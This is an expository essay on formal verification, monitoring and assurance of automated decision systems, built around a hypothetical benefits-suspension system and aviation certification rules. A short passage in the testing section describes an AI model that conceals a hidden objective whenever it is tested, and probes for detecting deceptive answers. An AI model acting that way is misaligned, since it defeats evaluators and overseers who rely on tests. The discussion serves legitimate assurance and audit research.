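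The proof would not have helped find the missing older candidates. A population model fitted to the records would give them a probability of zero, and the ratio for a group with no members is undefined. A proof of individual fairness would cover a hypothetical candidate aged 60 but would not reveal that no such candidate had ever appeared.

A proof could have covered some of the other disparities. Overall averages hid several of them, though Galdón-Clavell presents them as findings that a model-only audit misses. A developer could prove parity separately for full-time or mid-salary vacancies if asked, but no proof about the search, however detailed, could cover the analysts' shortlists.

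In the audit, 24 per cent of the records lack the candidate's gender. There are no data on skills or experience, so differences in qualifications might explain part of the disparities. One person can appear in many pairings, which makes the results look more statistically significant than they are. The absence of older candidates may be an error in the dataset. The agency does not systematically collect results after the shortlist, so even the equal hiring rates are uncertain.

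The auditors also could not determine how much of each disparity came from the pool of candidates, the platform or the analysts. If the vendor had disclosed its matching rules, a proof that they treat equally qualified men and women alike would have let the auditors rule out one explanation and concentrate on the filters and the shortlists.

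## Changes after verification and monitoring in use

The persistence premise is that everything the proof relied on is still true. The theorem remains valid, but three kinds of later change can make one of the other premises false, and the proof then no longer supports the claim.

| Change | Instance in the benefits system | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the system | The vendor retrains the scoring network, and some claims that scored at most 0.65 now score 0.72 | Running system |
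| The population or environment shifts | A factory closes, claims double, and officers no longer review every flagged file within 30 days | Assumed data |
| People adapt to the decisions | Officers find that flags are usually right and start confirming them without opening the file | Property, because *reviewed* no longer means that a person examined the claim |

People also adapt to the systems that make decisions about them. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a college that announces a cutoff grade. Students below the cutoff can pay for private tuition to reach it, so the announcement changes the grades the college receives. Benefit claimants who learn that a second employer triggers a review might leave a small job off the form. A population model fitted to last year's forms would then be wrong.

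Comparing the installed software with the verified version can reveal only the first kind of change. Even that comparison requires access to both versions.

### Silent updates

An agency that runs the vendor's software on its own computers can compare files to check whether the software has changed. It has less control if the system sends documents to an AI model on another company's servers, for example to read payslips. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can tell which version of such a model they are using. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users without a corresponding public disclosure. The provider may change the model or the instructions, filters and routing rules around it.

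Two researchers examined nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. One answered 29 questions about each provider, using public documents, archived pages and ordinary access to the providers' interfaces. The other then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. They also tried to trace each provider's latest safety evaluation to the model that customers receive.

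| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Provider publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation offers a name that always refers to one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Provider publishes which version each general name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety evaluation names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| Outsiders can confirm that the evaluated model is the one in service | 0 of 9 |

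Anthropic was the only provider that named the tested version, and it met the criterion only partially, because some of its figures were the highest results across several internal versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so a customer who tested the model at the start and kept using that name would have ended up with a different model.

These results show what outsiders can verify, not what providers do internally, and Abraham and Bucknall do not treat a low score as evidence of misconduct. Although the evaluations are tests rather than proofs, a proof about a hosted model would also need evidence that it applies to the model in service.

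Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents. In practice, any change to the contents changes the hash, so an evaluator can record it and request the same version later. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the requested version, and the hash does not cover the customer's own settings, such as the threshold for flagging a claim.

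Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure:

- **Capability:** if results on a set of benchmarks or the model's refusals change by more than a set amount, or a new dangerous capability appears, the provider repeats the full evaluation.
- **Drift:** if answers to a large fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, the provider updates its documentation.
- **Component:** if the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the available tools, it discloses the change within a fixed period.

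They describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and warn that providers could optimise for the chosen tests while behaviour drifts elsewhere. The component trigger is the most useful one for a formal proof, because retraining could raise the scores of a few unusual claims above 0.70 and falsify a theorem without noticeably changing any benchmark result.

### Checking live decisions

Disclosure does not help with changes that nobody has noticed. A run-time monitor is a program that reads events as the system produces them and checks each against a stated condition. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that verification before deployment needs to be supplemented by monitoring because developers cannot settle assumptions about the environment until they know what it is.

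In the benefits system, a monitor could check the assumption that officers review flagged files within 30 days. If it raises an alarm on day 25, the office has five days to act. Another monitor could check property P itself by looking for an officer's decision whenever the payment system receives an instruction to suspend a payment. This monitor prevents the violation if it can block the instruction, but if it only reads the log afterwards, it reports the violation after the payment has stopped.

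*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that monitors cannot check every verified property directly. For example, no finite record can violate the property "every flagged claim is eventually reviewed", because an officer might still review a claim tomorrow, however long it has waited. Adding a deadline makes the property possible to monitor.

Some assumptions also cannot be observed directly, such as whether the data join attached the right person's tax record, but a monitor can estimate how likely they are to hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that verifies a system under explicit assumptions, then builds a monitor for each assumption and combines the monitors' estimates. If a proof needs two assumptions with estimated probabilities of 0.95 and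 0.90, and the assumptions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.855. Even if they are not independent, it must lie between 0.85 and 0.90 if the two estimates are right. In tests on a mountain car (a standard control problem) and an underwater vehicle, the combined estimates were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

### Running estimates of fairness

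A single decision cannot show whether a system satisfies demographic parity, so a fairness monitor has to estimate rates from a growing record. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, do this in RTLola, a language for calculations on streams of timed events. For each group, their monitor computes

(favourable decisions + γκ) / (all decisions + κ)

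where γ is a starting guess for the rate and κ is the number of imaginary decisions that the guess counts for. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 24, rejecting the first woman lowers the estimate for women only to 12/25, or 0.48, instead of 0. The monitor raises an alarm if the groups' estimates differ by more than a chosen limit.

In a simulated hiring process that accepted 50 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, with a limit of 0.1, the monitor raised constant alarms from about time point 85. It raised none for a fair process. A second test used records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The tool's predictions cover two years, so the monitor could not identify a false "high risk" label until two years had passed without a new offence. Once the first such outcomes arrived, the monitor showed within a month that false positive rates for African-American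 and European-American defendants differed by more than 0.1.

The method gives no error bounds, so the user has to balance missed unfairness against false alarms. With κ = 100, ten rejections in a row lower a small group's estimated acceptance rate only from 50 to about 45 per cent. With κ = 54 and a limit of 0.085, the monitor still raised 1,031 alarms over 200,000 simulated events for an algorithm designed to equalise acceptance rates.

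Henzinger and colleagues' monitors report an interval instead. To compare approval rates, a monitor can pair the first decision for group A with the first for group B, and so on, and average the differences. After t pairs, the error at a confidence level of 1 − δ is at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) / t)

For 95 per cent confidence and an error of 0.1, this requires about 740 decisions in each group. If one group makes up 2 per cent of claims, the agency would need about 37,000 claims.

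An agency that checks the monitor every day should use the uniform version. Its intervals are wider, but there is a 95 per cent probability that all of them contain the true value.

The monitor's updates were fast, averaging between 13 and 54 microseconds each on a 2017 laptop in simulations of bank lending and college admissions. The results were much worse when the monitor could observe only part of the process, such as an applicant's group but not their credit score. Reducing the error to 0.1 for demographic parity would have taken about a trillion observations, partly because the method relied on a very pessimistic estimate of how quickly past states of the simulated process stop affecting later ones.

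These monitors are built on the assumption that the underlying probabilities never change, which seriously limits their ability to detect change. Suppose the benefits system treats men and women equally for 20,000 decisions in each group, and an update then lowers women's rate of immediate payment by 20 percentage points. The average difference over the whole record will not reach 10 points until the system has made another 20,000 decisions in each group. Restarting the monitor after each update avoids this delay, but requires somebody to report each update.

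No monitor can handle every kind of change. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove this for long-run fairness using coin tosses. One process always produces tails, while another produces tails for the first k tosses and heads after that. Their records are identical through toss k, so no monitor can determine by then which long-run average will follow. A monitor can always report how a system has treated people so far, but forecasting how it will treat them requires an assumption about how the system may change.

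### ModelPlex and safe fallbacks

For systems that control machines, a method called ModelPlex derives the monitor from the verified model itself. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, illustrate it with a water tank that must not overflow. The tank has a maximum level m and a current level x. A controller chooses the flow f, in or out, at least once every ε seconds. They prove that the tank stays safe if every chosen flow satisfies

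−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

If m is 1, x is 0.6 and ε is 2 seconds, the controller may add at most 0.2 units per second, which would just fill the tank before the next decision.

A monitor that waited for x to exceed m would raise the alarm after the tank had overflowed. ModelPlex instead uses a theorem prover to turn the model into a formula about two successive measurements, which is true only if the model allows a step from the first to the second. It produces three kinds of monitor:

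1. A controller monitor checks each proposed action before the machine carries it out.
2. A model monitor checks whether the latest measurements fit the model's description of the physical world.
3. A prediction monitor checks whether a disturbance of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next check.

If a check fails, the system switches to a fallback that the developers have already proved safe. In Mitsch and Platzer's simulation, the controller monitor rejected an excessive flow after 4 seconds and the fallback drained the tank. Later, water entered slightly faster than the model allowed. The model monitor detected this, but the controller monitor could not because the command itself was acceptable. The fallback again kept the tank safe. The fallback's safety guarantee depends on a known limit to how far reality can depart from the model.

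The controller can be a neural network that nobody has verified. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the method to a network that drives a car on a highway. The monitor checks the network's actions, not its weights, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof. A badly retrained network would trigger the fallback more often.

The benefits agency could use a similar check on each claim's history. If a claim was Flagged yesterday and is Suspended today with no review in between, its history matches no path in the model. The check would catch the contractor's overnight script, which suspends payments directly in the database. The fallback would be to resume payment until an officer decides.

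The monitor becomes part of the trusted base, since a fault in it could let a violation through. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) addresses this with a monitor written and proved correct in Lean for robots that work beside people, but the monitor is not yet connected to a physical robot or live sensors.

### Harms that monitoring cannot prevent or repair

A monitor can use only what the system records, so an estimate based on successful appeals will omit wrongful suspensions that nobody appealed.

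Statistical alarms also come after the decisions that reveal the problem. If each time point in the simulated hiring process was one applicant and half the applicants were women, the company would have rejected about 13 more women by the time the alarms became constant than if it had rejected women at the same rate as men. Baumeister and colleagues consider the two years without a verdict on COMPAS minor compared with the time such tools stay in use, but the delay still matters to defendants whom the tool wrongly labelled high-risk in those two years.

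Some systems go further and override decisions to bring the average back into a fair range. Suppose that 45 per cent of a group's first 10,000 decisions were favourable and the target is 50 per cent. The system would have to make all of the next 1,000 decisions for that group favourable to reach the target. This would correct the average, but the benefit would go to later applicants and not to those the system had wrongly refused.

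Finally, a monitor needs a safe fallback to switch to. According to *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), users typically supply the fallback case by case, although software can sometimes generate one. Draining a water tank, for example, is a harmless fallback. Continuing a benefit payment protects the household for now, but the agency may demand the money back if the claim turns out to be invalid. When two people apply for one job, there may be no safe fallback, because hiring either one rejects the other and delay can harm both.

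### Verifying again or reusing the proof

After a change to the software, the vendor can repeat the whole verification or keep the parts of the proof that the change does not affect. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), on the design of AI hardware and software, gives conditions for safe reuse. The developer must have a complete record of what each proof depends on, with no circular dependencies, and must recheck everything that the change affects.

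In the benefits system, the proof that no suspension precedes a review can remain valid after the network is retrained, because the workflow model allows for any scoring rule. The proof that certain low-income claims never score above 0.65 depends on the network's weights, so the vendor has to repeat it after retraining. If a manager edits the settings file that contains the threshold, and the vendor's list of dependencies omits that file, nobody will know to recheck the claim that these households are never flagged.

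When a network changes, a verifier can reuse part of an earlier proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a tool for networks that developers have compressed or fine-tuned. It reuses the way an earlier proof divided the problem into cases. For the earlier score, 0.65 + 0.09x − 0.09x, the verifier proved that the value stays below 0.70 by splitting the range of x in half. If fine-tuning changes the score to 0.66 + 0.07x − 0.07x, the same two halves give an upper bound of 0.695, which proves the new score is also below 0.70. If the score becomes 0.67 + 0.09x − 0.09x, the bound is 0.715 and the tool has to split the range further. In both cases the old proof saves time, but the verifier still has to check the new network.

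A change in the law may change the property to be verified but not the network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method for this case that reuses combinations of conditions ruled out by an earlier search, and explains when this reuse is sound.

The time saved by reusing proofs varies. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that stores regions of a network's intermediate values already proved safe. If the intermediate values for a new query fall within a stored region, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. When few queries did, creating and searching the stored regions could take longer than ordinary verification. The paper's own tool, which predicts when reuse will help, ran on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method.

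For a small scoring network, repeating the full verification after every update is usually better than reusing earlier proofs. The best tools can check networks the size of ACAS Xu's within minutes, and a full rerun does not rely on a list of dependencies. Reuse is more valuable for proofs that are millions of lines long.

Neither approach deals with a shift in the population or with officers who have stopped reading files, because these changes do not change the verifier's input. The agency would have to check again how long reviews take, who is claiming and how often officers wrongly confirm a flag.

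## How much a proof should count beside other evidence

An auditor who receives a proof usually has other evidence, such as test results, payment records and a monitor's log, and has to decide how much each should count. Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much weight proofs deserve. They disagree about the six premises that connect a proof's formal model to the system in use. Hardly anyone denies that a correctly checked proof is true of the model itself.

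### Three early objections

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described how mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to one another and using the result in their own work, and how they find most mistakes in the process. The three expected nothing similar for proofs about programs, which are long, tedious and of interest to almost nobody. They doubted the tools premise because no reader would catch an error in the proof, and the property premise because the specification of a real program can be as long and confusing as the program.

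Proof checkers have largely removed the doubt about whether a proof is valid. Tom Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports that Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries come to 180 million lines, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library. Nobody will read them, and nobody needs to if a small, well-tested program checks every step. But a checker cannot determine whether a specification states the right requirements, so that doubt remains.

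In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith recalled a false alarm from October 1960, when an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack because its radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. The designers had not thought of the moon, so the software could have met its specification and still raised the alarm. Smith argued that a proof compares a program with a specification, but both rest on the same model of the world, which no proof can compare with the world. His argument is an objection to the abstraction and property premises.

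Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) argued that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do. Fetzer reasoned that an algorithm is an abstract object that people can prove theorems about, while a running program is a physical process whose behavior they can learn only from experience. Ten computer scientists replied in a joint letter that Fetzer had misunderstood the aims of verification.

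Some advocates do make the claim that Fetzer attacked. An article in Defense One (2025) says that a proved system will behave as intended in all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined". It cites a quadcopter that expert teams failed to hack after the US defence research agency DARPA had protected its flight software with proofs. That is good evidence that proofs can keep attackers out. The broader claim is only partly right, because a proof covers combinations of events that nobody imagined but not a condition that the model leaves out, such as the moon.

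### The dispute over AI safety

Tegmark and Omohundro revived the case for proof on a much larger scale in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They want powerful AI systems to run only on hardware that first checks a proof that the systems obey stated rules, because even a superintelligent system "can't do what's provably impossible". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general plan that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The resulting guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm. In a note in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document from the British research funding agency ARIA, Dalrymple observes that the major AI companies' safety work does not aim at proof-like guarantees. *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?* (Shafto, Ono and Kominers, 2026) argues that mathematical verification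 must become a national mission.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) does not expect formal verification to provide strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, only guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a precise model of its effects on the human body and precise data about the body's starting state. Dickson also asks how buyers could know that the machine they have is the one the proof describes, and expects that guaranteeing this would require continuous physical inspection. These objections concern the abstraction, assumed-data, running-system and persistence premises.

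Omohundro replied in the comments below Dickson's essay that engineers need not verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. People cross some five million bridges that engineers designed using approximate models with known limits. A proof assistant could certify that a new bridge follows the established design rules, and anyone could recheck the certificate without trusting the designer. Another commenter objected that these rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary.

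His answer on DNA is more persuasive. He proposes that the synthesis machine refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a competent body. The proof would cover only the refusal, which engineers can state and prove, and not whether the sequence is harmless. The people who sign would have to judge that, just as a proof that every suspension has an officer's decision leaves the quality of that decision to the officer.

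The commenters also discussed the container ship that lost power and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. One pointed out that a power source in a circuit diagram never fails, so a proof at that level of detail would be trivial, while a proof from basic physics would be impossible. Omohundro conceded that engineers can't prevent all physical failures and can only limit their probability and the damage they do, which is close to what Dickson considers realistic.

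| Premise | Sceptics' objection | Proponents' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The model omits things its authors never considered | Engineers already rely on approximate models with known limits |
| Property | "Harmless" has no precise definition | Prove something narrower, such as "no synthesis without a signature" |
| Tools | Nobody will read the proof | Anyone can run a small proof checker |
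| Running system | The machine is physical and may differ from the one in the proof | Use hardware that detects tampering and then deletes its keys |
| Assumed data | Nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough | Prove limits on probabilities, and keep systems without such limits away from the public |
| Persistence | Inspections would never end | Keep verifiable records of how each part was made and maintained |

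The proponents have the stronger argument about tools. Omohundro predicted in 2024 that AI would soon make proofs quick and cheap, and for ordinary software it has. Dickson accepted that AI would help prove theorems but doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. Later evidence also supports that doubt, since AI-written models in the SysMoBench tests often did not match the code they described. In the other five rows, the proponents mostly answer with designs that somebody would still have to build, inspect or measure.

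### What testing cannot establish

An auditor who finds the sceptics convincing may not be able to rely on tests instead. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examine 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and argue that many of them call for evidence that tests cannot supply. Their main example is the claim that an AI model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same results as a model without one, so an auditor cannot distinguish the two by running more tests.

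The same reasoning applies to much simpler software. Suppose the benefits system has a rule that automatically suspends payments only for claims submitted outside office hours, and the auditors submit all their test claims during office hours. They will get the same results as they would from a system without it, but a proof about the complete program would expose the rule.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, even when nobody hides anything. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider random testing a practical way to get strong evidence of failure probabilities as low as about 1 in 10,000. By the zero-event rule, this takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Some aircraft functions are required to fail at most once in a billion hours, and showing that by testing would take three billion hours without a failure.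 A fleet of 100 aircraft flies about ten million hours in its lifetime.

Seth and Sankarapu consider testing sufficient to show that a system has some capability, and that its bias and sensitivity to small changes stay within limits. But Luck and colleagues showed that a company that knows the test data can prepare for the tests.

Seth and Sankarapu want audits for hidden objectives to use evidence from inside the model, such as the output of linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal values. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, probes with those rates would still raise about ten false alarms for every real detection. The probes also require access to the model's weights, which independent auditors usually lack.

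Formal verification does not fill this gap either, because nobody has a formal definition of "no hidden objective". It is much better suited to a claim such as "no route leads to suspension without an officer's decision", which also asserts that something is absent but has a precise meaning.

The paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the step from the result to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. By this definition, the benefits vendor's statement that its system is "formally verified" is as fragile as a claim based on tests alone, unless the vendor also supplies the model and evidence for the six premises.

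### Assurance cases and the sum of the doubts

An assurance case specifies how each kind of evidence supports a safety claim. Littlewood and Rushby describe engineers starting with claims that list the events to avoid and how often each may happen. Once a claim about one component is supported, it can serve as evidence in the case for the whole system.

For the benefits system, the top claim might be that version 4.2 never suspends a payment at this agency before a named officer has entered a decision. The argument branches into the six premises, and the auditors use the evidence for each premise to estimate how likely it is to be false. The figures here are invented.

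| Premise | Evidence | Remaining doubt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | A replay of 300,000 finished claims finds no step that the model lacks | 3 |
| Property | The formulas reject every bad design on the caseworkers' list | 2 |
| Tools | A second, independent checker accepts the certificate | 0.1 |
| Running system | Test claims follow the designed route, and no other program can write to the payment records | 2 |
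| Assumed data | In a sample of recent files, officers decided every case within 30 days | 5 |
| Persistence | A monitor compares live claims with the model, and staff log every update | 3 |

The proof is not in the table because it provides the step from the six premises to the top claim. The table also shows where more evidence would not help. For example, another 10,000 test claims could reduce the doubt about the running system, but not the doubt about whether the formula means what the agency thinks it means.

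The probability that at least one premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities:

3 + 2 + 0.1 + 2 + 5 + 3 = 15.1 per cent

This holds however the doubts are related. If they were independent, the exact figure would be

1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97

or about 14.2 per cent. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 5 per cent, the largest single doubt.

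Replacing the vendor's verifier with a perfect one would lower the limit from 15.1 to 15.0 per cent. Checking more files and halving the doubt about the assumed data would lower it to 12.6 per cent. A better tool can still be worth buying if it verifies a more detailed model or the compiled program, because that reduces the doubt about abstraction or the running system.

These percentages are judgements. The replay of 300,000 claims gives some basis for the 3 per cent, but there is no record of how often a formula that passes such a review turns out to be wrong. If the auditors are unsure whether the doubt about the assumed data is 5 or 15 per cent, they should report a total of 15.1 to 25.1 per cent.

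To estimate a rate of harm, the auditors need other evidence about how often the system fails. The doubt of 15.1 per cent does not mean that 15.1 per cent of households will lose their payments. If all six premises are true, the system suspends nobody without a decision. If any premise is false, the claim may still happen to be true, or the system may wrong one household or thousands.

### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

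Littlewood and Rushby found a way to combine a doubt about a proof with a failure rate from tests. Their idea came from the protection system of the British nuclear plant Sizewell B, in which either of two subsystems could shut down the reactor. The primary subsystem had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so it had to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must shut down). The secondary subsystem was hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

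Call the complex subsystem A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The whole system fails only if both subsystems fail. If B is perfect, this never happens.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
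3. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs would underestimate how often they fail together, because both tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Suppose that 1 per cent of cases are difficult, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else, giving each a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the programs fail independently of each other within the difficult cases, both fail together in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all cases, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the product of their rates. Step 3 avoids this problem because perfection is a property of B as a whole and does not vary from case to case.

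The benefits agency could use the same design. A would be the claims software, and B would be a gate of a few dozen lines that blocks any suspension without an officer's signed decision. A demand is a claim whose payment must continue because no officer has decided it. Suppose tests show that the software wrongly orders a suspension on 1 demand in 1,000, and that the doubts about the gate's proof add up to 15.1 per cent. The bound is then about 15 wrongful suspensions per 100,000 demands, compared with 100 for the software alone. If the gate's simplicity reduces the doubt to 1 per cent, the bound falls to 1 per 100,000.

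That last figure is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99 per cent chance that the gate stops every such suspension, and a 1 per cent chance that it is imperfect and up to 100 in 100,000 get through. An agency with only one such system will experience one or the other, not the average.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that a valid proof does not make the gate perfect in this sense, because the specification may be wrong, so the doubt p_B has to include that possibility. They consider values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a highly assured subsystem, but say that nobody yet has experience in assessing such values.

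### Faults that both parts share

The bound also requires A and B to have as little in common as possible. Assessors never know p_A and p_B exactly, and a failure of A may make them wonder whether the developers of both parts misunderstood the requirements. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) state in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor's beliefs about p_A and p_B will not be independent.

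Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both parts, and assume that such a fault always causes a failure:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

Here p_A and p_B are the assessors' average estimates when there is no common fault. In the paper's example, C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100. The result is about 2 in 100,000, and half of that comes from C. A better proof of B could remove at most the other half.

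In the benefits system, the claims software and the gate might read officers' decisions from the same table. If a nightly job writes false decisions into that table, both will accept them. Assessors who put the chance of such a fault at 1 in 1,000 get a bound of about 101 per 100,000, so by that estimate the gate provides no benefit. The agency would gain far more by having the gate check each officer's signature against a separate record than by proving the gate's code again.

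The 2012 paper also describes a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that does not assume independent beliefs about p_A and p_B. An assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that p_B is too, can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The limit of 1 in 100 million is the product of the two separate limits, and the doubts of 5 and 10 per cent add up to 15 per cent, just as the doubts about the six premises add up.

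A safeguard can also act when it should not. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays temporarily went blank. The aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated such rates as physically implausible, flagged the equipment carrying the data as faulty, and triggered an automatic reset. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor worked exactly as required, so a proof of its code would not have helped.

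They recommend requiring stronger evidence that a monitor won't raise false alarms when those alarms would do more damage. If the benefits gate wrongly blocks a suspension that an officer has approved, the agency pays an invalid claim for a little longer and may be able to recover the money. The agency can therefore accept much weaker evidence that this fault won't occur than it would need for a fault that stops a household's payment.

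## What regulators already require of verification evidence

The auditors of the benefits system must decide for themselves how much weight to give a proof. In civil aviation, published rules specify when a manufacturer may use a proof instead of a test or review, and what it must show alongside the proof. The main laws on automated decisions about people in the European Union, New York City, Colorado and California require documents, statistics and monitoring, but contain no comparable rules for proofs.

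### When a proof counts in aviation

Aviation authorities approve airborne software mainly against the standard DO-178C. It lists objectives and developers are expected to provide evidence for each, but it doesn't prescribe how to develop the software. The developer works from high-level requirements to low-level requirements, then to source code, and finally to the executable machine code that runs on the aircraft. The developer has to show that each stage complies with the one before.

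A supplement called DO-333, published in 2011, explains how formal verification can provide this evidence. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the draft in 2010 on behalf of the group that wrote it, so details of the final text may differ. The draft set five conditions:

1. The notation has a precise syntax and a mathematically defined meaning.
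2. The analysis is sound.
3. The developer describes and justifies every assumption, such as a limit on the range of an input or a feature of the target computer.
4. A review or analysis shows that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the requirement in words.
5. If the developer proved the property of the source code, further evidence shows that it also holds of the executable.

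The first two conditions would exclude some of the neural-network proofs that competitions accept. SobolBox, a verifier whose developer calls its proofs unsound, would earn no credit. Many other tools would have trouble meeting the first condition, because the ONNX files they read have no official mathematical meaning.

The third condition requires more than disclosure. Under the aviation rule, the benefits vendor would have to state its assumption that officers review flagged files within 30 days and justify it with evidence such as staffing levels and records of past delays.

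In the fourth condition, "conservative" means that the requirement is true whenever the formal statement is true. Property P is not conservative for the claim that no household loses payment without human review, because P allows the computer to cut a payment to one cent. Brown and colleagues add that showing a formal statement is conservative may be difficult if the gap between the words and the notation is too large.

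The fifth condition concerns the compiler. A developer can either verify the translation from source code to machine code or avoid that step by analysing the executable directly. Airbus analyses the executable for some properties, including a program's maximum running time and stack memory use.

### Requirements that nobody wrote

A developer who relies on tests also has to show that there were enough of them. Under DO-178C, the developer tests every requirement and then performs a structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code the tests exercised. If the tests never ran some of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose.

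Measuring structural coverage could reveal a fault that random testing would probably miss. If no test claim triggered the 30-day rule, the coverage report would list the code for automatic suspension as unexecuted, and someone would have to explain why that code was there.

Coverage figures of this kind don't help assess a proof, because a proof already considers every path through the code. A proof cannot reveal a requirement the developer forgot. The draft of DO-333 therefore replaced structural coverage with four checks, which would work as follows in the benefits system.

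| Check | What it could find in the benefits system |
|---|---|
| The developer verifies every assumption behind each proof | Files that wait longer than 30 days |
| The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output | No requirement states when the system may reduce a payment |
| The code contains no unintended dependence of outputs on inputs | The flag depends on the claimant's address, which no requirement mentions |
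| A review identifies code that can never run or that someone has switched off | An automatic suspension rule that a settings file can reactivate |

If the developer cannot show that the requirements are complete, the draft requires a return to structural coverage analysis.

These checks compare the software with its requirements, so they would not establish that a requirement is a good one. Software engineers call a requirement that they add during design a "derived requirement". A programmer might add the 30-day rule, for example, to stop old files from piling up. A proof could then show that the software suspends payment on the day the rule requires. Brown and colleagues state that formal methods cannot show that a derived requirement is correctly defined or has a reason to exist, and they leave that to human review.

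### A flight guidance system

In 2012 NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show developers and authorities how to use the new supplement. The result, Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, applies three kinds of formal verification to a two-channel flight guidance system. One study uses theorem proving, another model checking, and the third abstract interpretation, which calculates safe over-approximations of what a program can do. According to NASA's summary, the material does not represent a complete certification effort. It concentrates on the evidence a developer could submit for the verification objectives.

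A flight guidance system compares an aircraft's movement with its intended path and calculates corrections. To see how the rules apply to such a system, take an invented requirement: exactly one channel guides the aircraft at any time. An engineer worried about conflicting commands might formalise it as

G ¬(left ∧ right)

This is not conservative, because it is also true if neither channel is active. A conservative version is

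G((left ∧ ¬right) ∨ (¬left ∧ right))

When the pilot switches from left to right, the left channel stops at once and sends a message, which the right channel receives one step later. The first formula holds, but a model checker finds a violation of the second, because nothing guides the aircraft for one step. If the engineers instead keep the left channel active until the right one confirms that it has started, both may be active for a step. They can synchronise the channels or ask for a requirement that tolerates a brief gap.

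The requirement comes from the design of the whole aircraft, so anyone asking for a new one would have to involve the people responsible for it, who would consider whether one step without guidance is safe. In the benefits example, by contrast, the vendor could weaken its formula without telling anyone at the agency.

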